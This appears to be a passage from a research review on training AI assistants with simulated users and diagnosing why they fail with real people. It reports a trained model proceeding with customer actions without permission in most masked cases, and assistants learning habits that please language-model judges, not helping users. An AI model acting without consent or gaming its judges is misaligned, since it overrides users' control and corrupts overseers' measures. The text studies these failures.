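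The untrained baseline can also reveal overfitting that the raw scores hide. Suppose training with an unusually difficult simulator raises an assistant's score with that simulator from 30 to 60. The trained assistant also scores 60 with real people, but the untrained assistant scores 45 with them. Although the final scores match, training added 30 points with the simulator and only 15 with people, so half the gain did not transfer.

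Simulators can be more difficult than people. In one τ-bench task, the customer is reluctant to share personal information. The person who played this role asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. MIMESIS-9B, a simulator that Phan and colleagues trained on human conversations, kept refusing to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer.

New partners are most informative if they are about as hard to help as people are. Zhou and colleagues measure this by sorting tasks into five levels of difficulty, comparing the agent's success with simulated and real customers at each level, and averaging the gaps. They compare level by level because a simulator could make easy tasks harder and hard tasks easier and still match the overall success rate. Using this measure, Phan and colleagues found an average gap of 6.9 percentage points for MIMESIS-9B and 18.8 for GPT-5.5.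 Groups of real people differed from one another by 8.1 points. It is unclear here too which agent the human figures come from, so the ranking of the two simulators is more reliable than the exact gaps.

Tests with real people come last because they cost the most. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but claims about real users still need evidence from real users. They suggest giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The investigator also has to test the untrained assistant with real people, because otherwise they can't tell whether people are just harder to help than simulators.

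The scoring method should also stay the same when the partner changes. In the τ-bench study, customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward successful, and 33% of the rewarded ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. An investigator who replaces the simulator with people, and the automatic reward with their opinions, could therefore create or hide a drop in scores even if the assistant behaves the same way.

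### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, carried out most of this procedure. They started from one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained a separate copy with each of four simulated users. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

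- **Basic role-play:** a prompt tells the model to act as a user with a certain intention, and the model writes all of the user's messages.
- **Real openings:** the first message comes from a real person in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and the model role-plays the rest.
- **Personas:** the conversation has a real opening, and the prompt may also tell the model to be impatient, make typing errors or ask things the assistant can't answer.
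- **Fine-tuned:** the conversation has a real opening, and the model has had further training on what the people in WildChat wrote.

The assistant was not given the user's intention and had at most five turns to help. Two other language models, which were given the intention, rated its helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward. Every run used the same judges, judge instructions, starting model and training algorithm. Each run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

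Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants picked a topic from a list so that they would know something about it. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

People preferred the assistant trained with basic role-play to the initial assistant 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training with this simulator made no detectable difference to their preferences. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the initial one 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained with basic role-play 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%).

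So the choice of simulator affected how much people liked the assistant. But the 50.6% doesn't show that the role-play-trained assistant did worse with people than with its training partner, since it might have learned nothing useful in training. To tell, we need its scores with both the partner it trained with and a new one.

Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator and rescaled the judges' scores to 0–100. With the basic role-play simulator, the initial assistant scored 68.5 and the assistant trained with it scored 88.5. With the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 60.9 and 72.9. The initial assistant's score fell by 7.6 points and the trained assistant's by 15.6, an excess drop of 8.0 points. The gain from training was 20.0 points with basic role-play and 12.0 with the fine-tuned simulator.

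The same subtraction works for the other assistants. The table shows how many points each one gained over the initial assistant with each partner. The last row gives the gains with a second simulator, which was fine-tuned on later conversations with other chatbots and was not used to train the assistants.

| Tested with | Initial assistant's score | Gain after training with basic role-play | Gain after training with real openings | Gain after training with personas | Gain after training with fine-tuned simulator |
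|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 19.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play kept 19.6 points of its 20.0-point gain when real openings replaced invented ones. Unfamiliar first messages therefore explain little of its loss, and most of it must come from how the user continues the conversation. A turn-by-turn comparison supports this. The assistant trained with real openings fell further behind the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator as conversations with that simulator went on, while the gap stayed about the same in conversations with the role-playing user.

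The persona column shows the risk of relying on one new partner. The excess drop is only 1.3 points with the first fine-tuned simulator, so an investigator who tested only that one might conclude that adding personas had nearly solved the problem, but the drop is 5.0 points with the second. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator lost nothing when paired with the second fine-tuned simulator, gaining 21.7 points compared with 21.6 with its own partner.

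The published margins of error imply that the 8.0 is uncertain by roughly 0.7 points either way, if the errors are independent. This range reflects the choice of test conversations but not random variation between training runs, and Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of each size per simulator. However, repeating the training with a smaller assistant gave the same ranking on a separate benchmark.

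The subtraction also assumes that a harder partner lowers every assistant's score by the same number of points, although an assistant at 88.5 is closer to the maximum of 100 than one at 68.5. If difficulty instead removed the same proportion of each score, the role-play-trained assistant should have scored 78.7 with the fine-tuned simulator, and the excess drop would be 5.8. If difficulty multiplied each assistant's distance from 100 by the same factor, the excess drop would be 12.8. The size of the excess drop depends on which assumption is used, but there is an excess drop under all three.

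Comparing trained assistants doesn't require this assumption. The assistant trained with basic role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator score within 0.2 points of each other when tested with basic role-play. The gap is 9.6 points when they are tested with the fine-tuned simulator, and 9.8 with a second fine-tuned simulator that neither was trained with. Carroll and colleagues' upper limit for the proxy human in Overcooked served the same purpose.

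Phan and colleagues tested transfer to more partners, but didn't test the agents with the users they had trained with. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the user, then tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS-9B, compared with about 18.5 for the untrained agent. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored highest with all nine users. MIMESIS-9B therefore seems to be the better training partner, at least for agents that will help other simulated users. The comparison included no real people.

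However, we can't compute an excess drop without scores for each agent with its own training partner. This matters for a persuasion task that was part of training, where the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored below the untrained agent with all eight users that would play the role. (The ninth, Claude Opus 5, refused, so every agent scored zero with it.) The agent may have severely overfitted to GPT-5.5, or it may have become worse at persuading GPT-5.5 too, if training favoured the other tasks at the expense of this one.

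### Partner or judge

Suh and colleagues conclude that the role-play-trained assistant failed with people because it had adapted to a narrow range of user behaviour. The excess drop of 8 points supports this, but the trained assistant still beat the initial assistant by 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, which it had not trained with. If those 12 points reflected better help, people should have noticed some improvement.

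The assistant may instead have learned habits that the judges score highly. The scores in the cross-simulator test appear to come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward, so such habits would raise the score with any simulated user. Suh and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to favour long answers. The participants' comments also fit this explanation. Some praised the role-play-trained assistant for its thoroughness and polish, but others often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. If so, part of the failure came from a misspecified reward, and a better simulated user would not have fixed that part.

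People's choices between the assistants are a further hint. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on it scores 21.6 judge points higher than the initial assistant and 9.6 higher than the role-play-trained one. People preferred it to these two at almost the same rate, 58.1% and 57.3%. The 12 points between the role-play-trained assistant and the initial one therefore seem to have made almost no difference to people, while the remaining 9.6 made about as much difference as the full 21.6.

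Suh and colleagues also used different judges on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations for which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three other language models checked each reply against a list of requirements. The role-play-trained assistant beat the initial one 55.4% of the time, a small but significant gain, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. We would expect this result if many of the 12 points reflected the original judges' preferences. It isn't decisive, because the tasks changed along with the judges, and the new judges may share some of those preferences.

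Fitting to the judges can't by itself explain why people preferred one trained assistant over another, though, because all the assistants had the same judges in training. Training with these judges also doesn't rule out real improvement. Suh and colleagues trained one more assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies within real conversations, and the same judges scored them. On WildBench, this assistant beat the initial assistant 67.9% of the time and the role-play-trained one 63.0%.

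Changing the size of the simulator gives similar evidence. Assistants trained with larger and more capable role-playing models were not significantly better on WildBench. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, with the judges unchanged, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the initial assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%.

The two causes can also combine. A simulated user that never objects to a padded answer makes it easier for the assistant to please the judges without helping anyone. A more realistic user might complain, and the rest of the conversation would then go badly enough for the judges to notice. An assistant can benefit from other quirks of a simulator in the same way.

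The missing 12 points have more ordinary explanations as well. Real people differ from the fine-tuned simulator, so some of the gain could have carried over to that simulator but not to them. The human study could also have missed a modest benefit, since its confidence interval reaches 54.9%. Finally, each conversation continued from the reply the participant preferred, so an assistant often had to follow on from the other assistant's reply. This made the study a weak test of anything an assistant had learned about steering a whole conversation.

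To separate the partner's effect from the judge's, people, or at least unfamiliar judges, could rescore saved conversations with both the old and the new simulator. If they saw the full gain with the old partner and a smaller one with the new partner, the partner would be responsible. If they saw little gain even with the old partner, the original judges would be responsible. Until someone does this, the results support a narrower conclusion than the one Suh and colleagues draw. The choice of simulator changed how useful the assistant was to people, and the role-play-trained assistant probably overfit to its partner, but overfitting may explain only part of the 50.6%.

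### Eight human models in Minecraft

In the house-building game that Laidlaw and colleagues created, a judge's taste cannot affect the score. The goal θ is a plan of the finished house. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point if it takes the building further from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the human player. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible through reinforcement learning, one with the PPO algorithm and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions, and one from both. The last three combined each imitator with a planning algorithm to choose actions that were both productive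 and typical of people.

They first checked how well each model fitted real players. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better. They also compared how fast the models and real people built houses without help. These are the results for the two efficient builders, the two models that used all the recordings, and people:

| Player | Cross-entropy with people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
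|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient builders are poor models of people in both their single actions and their speed. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and make it much slower than real people. Adding planning makes the predictions slightly worse but brings the speed close to that of real people.

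Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with the other seven, for 100 games per pair. In most pairs, the house was at least as complete as when the human model built alone, and the human model needed fewer actions. The assistants trained with the planning imitators did best overall, so the most accurate predictor of human actions was not the best training partner. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's finding that predictive accuracy is not enough.

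The assistant tested with real people was the one trained with the planning imitator that had learned from all the recordings. When paired with that imitator, the assistant reduced the imitator's actions per house from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper.

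Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. At least part of what it had learned from a simulated partner therefore carried over to real ones.

The gap between 3.1 and 4.0 is the room left for improvement, but it may not come from training with a simulated human. No expert played with the simulated human, so the assistant may have been just as far behind an expert there.

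The study also leaves open how well cross-partner tests predict success with people, because only one of the eight assistants was tested with people. If the assistant trained with the PPO builder had also played with the participants, we would know whether its poor results with other human models carried over to people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the trained assistant that did better with unfamiliar simulators, but this is only partial evidence because the experiment tested just two trained assistants with people.

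### The same drop from different faults

An excess drop doesn't show what is wrong with the assistant, even if it reappears with real people. In the workshop, an untrained assistant that picks a tool at random scores 0.5 with both the simulated person and real people. The trained assistant scores 1.0 with the simulated person and 0.4 with real people, so the excess drop is 0.6, more than the 0.5 it gained in training. The excess drop would be the same whether the assistant has the wrong goal, trusts glances too much or gets lost on six trips out of ten.

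The role-play-trained assistant in Suh and colleagues' experiment could have any of these faults. Its new partner, the fine-tuned simulator, withholds information and sends ambiguous messages. The assistant may not know how to draw out the missing details. It may mistake a vague message for a complete request, because its training partner was usually more explicit. Or it may aim to produce the polished drafts that satisfied its training partner, whatever the new user wants. In all three cases, its replies could get worse during the conversation, as happened with the assistant trained with real openings.

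On the WildBench checklists, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was more specific, clearer and more even-handed than the initial assistant, but no better at arithmetic or at writing correct code. This narrows the possibilities a little, since people probably liked it for something other than a greater ability to solve problems. But working with a vague or impatient person is also a skill, and the role-play-trained assistant may never have had the chance to learn it.

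## Testing whether the assistant lacks the skill

Once an assistant shows an excess drop in performance with unfamiliar partners, it makes sense to test for missing skill before looking for a wrong goal. An assistant that can't do a task will fail at it whatever its goal, so its failures reveal little about that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with standard capability tests for the same reason.

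Each of the five tests below changes one thing about the assistant or its situation. The table shows what to expect if the assistant only has the wrong goal or only lacks the skill.

| Change | Lack of skill | Human-model error | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what the person says gets lost | Does worse, and asks at the wrong moments or repeats itself | Does worse, and acts as if it had heard everything | Carries on as before if its goal never depended on the lost words |
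| The assistant receives the missing information | Improves if it only lacked the skill to obtain it | Improves | Does not improve |
| A correct step replaces a faulty one | Succeeds until the task needs the same skill again | Succeeds if the step was its guess about what she wants | Goes back to pursuing its own goal |
| Brief tuning on human episodes | Improves slowly | Improves quickly, even without a reward | Improves quickly, but only if the tuning rewards or demonstrates the right action |
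| Practice in the situations new partners create | Improves | Improves little | Improves only if those situations make the wrong goal costly |

In the workshop, for example, a machine might drown out half the person's words as she says which tool she needs. An assistant whose goal is to bring the tool she looks at will bring the same tools as before, because it never used her words. Several cells in the table overlap, so an investigator will usually need more than one test.

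### Losing part of what the person says

Telling a simulated user to be vaguer, or swapping in a different model, may also change the user's goal and knowledge, so a drop in success could have several causes. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the simulated user the same and changed only what the assistant received. They replaced each sentence in the user's replies, with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, with a marker reading "inaudible", but always delivered the opening message whole. The user's goal and knowledge stayed the same, and its copy of the conversation still contained its complete messages, with no sign of what the assistant had missed.

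A customer might ask to return a water bottle, giving the order number and requesting a refund to the original card. If the assistant doesn't receive the sentence with the order number, it has to ask for the number or look it up through the customer's account.

Bao and colleagues trained two small language models, with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, using a clear simulated user. They tested the models on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, a set of bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table gives success rates with clear users and with the heaviest masking, along with the excess drop.

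| Benchmark and model | Untrained, clear → masked | Trained, clear → masked | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, 4B | 46.7% → 32.0% | 53.9% → 41.2% | −2.0 |
| τ²-bench, 2B | 41.2% → 30.7% | 40.2% → 33.3% | −3.6 |
| ToolWOZ, 4B | 77.3% → 69.0% | 85.5% → 74.6% | 2.6 |
| ToolWOZ, 2B | 49.0% → 40.7% | 74.9% → 63.7% | 2.9 |

On τ²-bench, the untrained 4B model loses 14.7 points and the trained one loses 12.7, so training added no partner-specific loss. On ToolWOZ, the trained models lose slightly more than the untrained ones, but the difference could easily be noise, since three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. The difference is also small compared with the 2B model's gains in success from training, which were 25.9 points with clear users and 23.0 with masked ones.

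These models cope badly with lost information, but they did so before they ever trained with the simulated user.

The τ²-bench comparison used only 34 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Masking also doesn't change the simulated user's habits. An assistant that had overfitted to the user's politeness, for example, might lose no extra performance when masking removes some of the user's sentences.

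Training did make the model more likely to act without a customer's permission, which the success rates don't show. When masking removed a customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with clear users, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward on τ²-bench depends only on the final state of the database, so going ahead without permission isn't penalized if the customer would have agreed. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the model usually asked again before this training. It may have learned that customers always agree, or learned a goal in which their agreement doesn't matter.

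The visible marker also makes the test easier than real life, since people who leave something out don't flag the gap. An investigator could run the test twice, once marking where sentences were deleted and once leaving the deletions unmarked. An assistant that wrongly believes people say everything they need should fail only when the deletions are unmarked, while one that doesn't know how to recover lost information should fail both times.

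### Handing over what is missing

To get the assistant to ask for lost information, Bao and colleagues added a prompt saying that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the assistant should ask for a repeat before using the booking system. The assistant then asked five times as often after a masked reply. Under the heaviest masking on ToolWOZ, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, but both changes are within the noise.

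To find out what would help, they picked 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where masking seemed to have removed a detail the task needed. They copied each conversation up to that point and continued it four times under each of several conditions. The gains below are relative to leaving the reply masked, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points.

| Change at the fork | Gain in points | Share of the gain from restoring the reply |
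|---|---|---|
| Restore the full reply | 11.0 | 100% |
| Make the assistant ask for a repeat once | 4.5 | 41% |
| Tell the assistant which booking details are missing | 1.5 | 14% |
| Make the assistant ask whenever something is masked | 1.3 | 12% |

The assistant does better when it gets the full reply, so it can use the information in it. This is evidence against a wrong objective, at least one that ignores what the customer wants. An assistant whose only goal was to complete a booking, no matter which, would gain little from learning which one the customer wanted.

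Bao and colleagues later found an error in the script that had selected the forks. In 39 of the 150 forks, masking had removed no required booking detail, and six more had partly wrong labels. In the 105 correctly labelled forks, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points, while asking once gained 3.0, or 25% as much. In the 39 forks with no required detail removed, asking once gained nearly as much as restoring the reply (7.2 points compared with 7.7). Masking may have removed a search preference in these forks, which could be easier to recover than a booking detail.

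The error also weakens the 14% figure, because in those 39 forks a list of missing booking details could not have shown what the customer had lost.

### When the assistant knows what is missing and does nothing

If the 14% figure is correct, it needs explaining. An assistant that can identify which detail is missing but doesn't ask for it may lack the skill to work out the right next step, or it may have no reason to ask because its goal doesn't require the detail.

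One way to separate skill from motive is to test the parts of a task on their own. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a given goal. They measure it as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimates the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. It tests the model on each part of a task separately, then simulates how the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy instrument to measure the blocks' heights. The models tested, from early 2025 and before, took fewer measurements when measuring was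 a step towards a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

An equivalent test for the booking assistant would be a short exchange in which its only job is to notice missing information and ask for it. If it does this well in isolation but badly during a booking, it has the skill but isn't using it. That still wouldn't prove that it lacks the motive, because it may instead lack the skill of combining several steps.

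Bao and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test. They asked the 4B models which booking details the customer had not yet provided. The models flagged 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those the customer had already provided. The much larger model that played the customer flagged 75% of the missing details and 2% of the others. Some of the labels were wrong, and a model's answers to such a question may not match its behavior during a booking. Even so, a lack of motive doesn't easily explain the 4B models' poor results, because finding the missing details was the whole task.

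Other behaviour looks more like incompetence than indifference. In about 70% of the conversations from ordinary training with masked users, the assistant exactly repeated an earlier request to the booking system, and most of these conversations reached the 16-turn limit. Repeating a failed search serves no plausible goal. In training on τ²-bench, a model asked again in 76% of cases when masking removed an order number, address or similar identifier, and 94% of these gaps closed. An assistant that didn't care about missing information would be unlikely to ask again so often.

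On this evidence, the models mainly lack the skill of keeping track of what the task still needs.

### Correcting one step and running the rest

Making the assistant ask once is an example of a more general method, in which researchers replace a single step and let the assistant continue from there. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated this method for simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. They divide a robot's capabilities into perception, memory, planning and decision, and use expert programs with access to the full map and labelled images to supply the correct output for each.

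When a robot fails, the method identifies steps where the robot's output differs from the correct one. It substitutes the correct output at one of these steps and reruns the rest of the journey. If the robot now succeeds, that error counts as a cause, and the method attributes the failure to the earliest such error. These corrections repaired between 81% and 97% of failures, with memory errors the hardest to repair and decision errors the easiest.

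The most useful step to correct in an assistant is its estimate of what the person wants. In the workshop, an investigator could correct this estimate to "hammer" while the person looks at the screwdriver. If the assistant brings the hammer, its goal and skills are adequate, and a false belief caused the failure. If it sets off for the hammer and gets lost, it lacks skill. If it brings the screwdriver, it probably has the wrong goal.

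Correcting an action is less informative. If the investigator puts the hammer in the assistant's hand, an assistant whose goal is to fetch whichever tool the person glances at will put the hammer down and fetch the screwdriver. An assistant whose goal is to help will do the same if it treats a glance as certain evidence of what the person needs.

In many assistants, one network turns the conversation directly into an action, so there is no separate estimate for an investigator to replace. She can then replace only a whole turn, as Bao and colleagues did. The method also needs an expert that can supply the right step and a simulator that can return to an exact moment, which is impossible with a real person.

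A successful repair proves that one correct step was enough, but the original fault may lie elsewhere. For example, a near-perfect route from the expert might rescue a robot that failed because it misread a landmark.

### Tuning on a few human episodes

An investigator can apply Shah and colleagues' definition of capability by tuning the assistant on a few episodes with real people. If it improves quickly, it probably already had the skill and failed because of a false belief or a wrong goal.

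A researcher can distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal by tuning the assistant only to predict what real people do next, without any reward. Better predictions should help an assistant that misreads people, but not one that has the wrong goal.

An older system for physical assistance works roughly this way. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that helps people with limited movement, for instance by scratching an itch whose location the robot can't observe. One part of the system, the encoder, condenses recent interaction into a short description of the person and learns to predict their next movement from it. Another part uses the description to choose the robot's actions.

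When paired with a new person, the system trains for a few more steps on predicting her movements. This training needs no reward and updates the encoder but not the part that chooses actions, so the procedure is close to a direct test for human-model error.

He et al. tried this in a simple task where the robot had to move a person to a hidden target. They tested the robot with simulated people whose targets lay in directions that did not appear in training. The extra steps improved the robot's performance with them, so at least part of its failure came from misreading people. The experiments included no real people.

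The main objection to tuning tests is that tuning may create what it is supposed to reveal. If the workshop assistant brings the right tools after twenty rewarded episodes, the episodes may have given it a new goal. This doesn't matter much when testing for skill, because twenty episodes are unlikely to teach an assistant to find its way around the benches. It could probably do that already, whatever its goal was. But the investigator can't conclude that its goal before tuning was to bring the needed tool.

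The objection is more serious if the tuning could also have taught the skill. One control is to compare the assistant with a system that learns from scratch on the same episodes. For a language model, the investigator should also tune a copy saved before the training with simulated users. If that copy improves just as fast as the assistant, the skill predates this training. If it improves faster, the training made the assistant slower to adapt.

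Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind using Overcooked in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents for 3 billion steps in randomly generated kitchens, then trained copies of them for 100 million more steps in one of the five standard kitchens. These copies did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had spent the full 3 billion steps in the standard kitchen, including agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play. The copies had only a thirtieth as much practice there, so most of their skill must have come from the earlier training. But the extra training also made them worse at working in kitchens they had never seen, so it had changed what they did as well as bringing out what they already knew.

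Another control is to measure how much the assistant learned from the tuning. Accuracy is not enough for this, because a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score and reach the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that adds up the extra error during learning:

EDL = Σᵢ [ loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples ]

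The loss measures, in bits, how badly the model predicts the right answer. The total is the amount of generally useful information the model learned from the examples.

For example, suppose two assistants each train on 100 examples, and both reduce their loss from 2 bits per example to 0.5. One makes the whole improvement after five examples, so it absorbs 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so it absorbs about 100 × 0.75 = 75 bits. The first had much less to learn, even though both end with the same loss.

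A low total is good evidence that the skill was already there, but it is little evidence of whether the goal is new, because switching between two goals that an assistant can already pursue could take a single bit. Donoway and colleagues note that some of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format. Their measure applies to examples with known answers, so an investigator who tunes with rewards would have to adapt it.

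Earlier work gives some reason to expect that a missing skill is hidden rather than lost. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few steps of further training on a relevant task could restore a hidden capability. The 4B model that stopped asking for a lost "yes" would be a good candidate for this test. If it needs only a few examples to start asking again, the training with clear users hid the skill without removing it.

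### Practising in the situations that new partners create

A new partner does unexpected things, which puts the assistant in unfamiliar situations. If the assistant improves with new partners after practising those situations with its old partner, it may only have lacked practice.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always name the animal from the bulb's number. Yet Bobs trained with one Alice failed with others, because they had learned only about the bulbs their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

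They then tested whether the same cause explains failures in Overcooked. They trained each of ten agents only in self-play, but started its games from situations that had come up when the agents played with each other. The average score with other agents rose from 96 to 198 in the ring-shaped kitchen, from 138 to 193 in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, and from 59 to 140 in a third kitchen.

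Gessler and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in Overcooked. The performance gap between playing with a copy and playing with other agents shrank by 87% in the second kitchen, but by 40% in the ring-shaped one and 58% in the third. The other agents were also not entirely new, since their games had supplied some of the starting situations.

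The improvements also don't rule out a wrong goal. An agent whose goal is to serve soup only from the top pot will lose points if a game starts with soup in the bottom one, so the new starting situations could correct its goal as well as its skill.

Varied starting situations helped much less in Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens, where only one cook can see the recipe. In one of them, the average score with other agents rose from −55 to −17, and in another it fell from −12 to −16. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong dishes. The same agents scored about 155 to 165 with copies of themselves. They had developed private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to other agents. This resembles human-model error, because an agent that relies on such signals has false beliefs about how its partner's behaviour conveys information.

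Varying the kitchen can also prepare an agent for new partners. Jha and colleagues trained agents in random kitchens that did not include the five standard ones, and each agent played only with copies of itself. In the standard kitchens, these agents still did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained there with many partners.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained in random kitchens scored higher with them than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than agents trained with the best specialised method. People rated them as more cooperative than the agents from that specialised method, and they had the fewest collisions. Staying out of a partner's way is a skill that works with almost anyone, and these agents apparently learned it without training with another partner.

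Practice can fail even when it covers the right situations. Bao and colleagues trained the 4B model with masked users on τ²-bench. Under the heaviest masking, it succeeded 39–40% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the model trained with clear users. With clear users, it did 7 to 9 points worse than that model. On ToolWOZ, training with masked users raised scores by a few points at most, within the noise. Neither mixing clear and masked users nor gradually increasing the masking reliably helped.

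Small models may fail to learn the skill because of how they are trained. The standard training algorithm gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for a missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. Bao and colleagues developed STAGPO, in which the assistant writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. With masked users on ToolWOZ, the 2B model reached 76.8% and the 4B model 81.5% when trained with STAGPO after a short warm-up. Standard training after the same warm-up reached 62.5% and 77.2%, although the 2B model reached 72.0% with standard training and no warm-up. The models could therefore learn more of the skill than standard training had taught them, so an investigator should try more than one training method before deciding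 that a skill is out of reach.

Training the assistant with new partners is a less informative test than training it on the situations those partners create, because it can correct skills and beliefs at once. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent with simulated people who adapt to it. The agent succeeded in 90% of games with eight unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. One competing agent always succeeded with two of the partners but only 40% of the time with the other six. Biswas and Kalwar's agent had learned to commit to a recipe first because its training partners tended to wait, which reflects a belief about partners as much as a skill.

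A poor result with new partners may also reflect what the developers asked for. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Overcooked. In all six new kitchens from Gessler and colleagues, programs by each of four leading models scored higher with independently written partners than any earlier method in the comparison. In the kitchen where self-play agents averaged −55 with each other, the models' programs averaged 129 to 137.

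Chirra and colleagues then gave the same models two different objectives. When the objective was to score as highly as possible with a copy of the same program, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their copies but lost more with other partners. The more capable models also did better when asked to write programs that worked well with independently written partners. Only the objective and the rule for choosing the final program differed, so a lack of ability in the models did not cause the large losses under the first objective.

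## Testing whether the assistant learned the wrong objective

An assistant may have the skills to work with unfamiliar people and still fail them because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Ordinary tasks seldom reveal this, since the wrong goal survived training because it led to the same actions as the right one. To tell which goal the assistant is pursuing, an investigator needs a conflict test, in which following the simulated human's habits and serving the real person's goal require different actions. An example is the person in the workshop who looks at the screwdriver and says "hammer".

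An assistant with the right goal can also fail such a test if its partner's strange behavior confuses it, so the test needs controls.

### Building a conflict test

Before running any sessions, the investigator writes down the suspected objective as a second reward function, which she can compute from the same recordings as the real one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. They suspected that the mouse would learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually lay, so they scored it on both goals, though they never trained it on the second.

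She then needs some partners for whom the two goals diverge and others for whom they agree. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues count as agreeing, pursuing the suspected goal perfectly never reduces reward on the true one. This includes mazes where the cheese is walled off, because every policy gets zero reward there. Similarly, a customer nobody could help provides no evidence about an assistant's goal.

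This matters if software does the searching. A program that looks for the partners with whom the assistant scores lowest will find the hopeless cases. It is better to look for high regret, the gap between what was possible and what the assistant achieved:

regret(a, p) = best achievable score with p − S(a, p)

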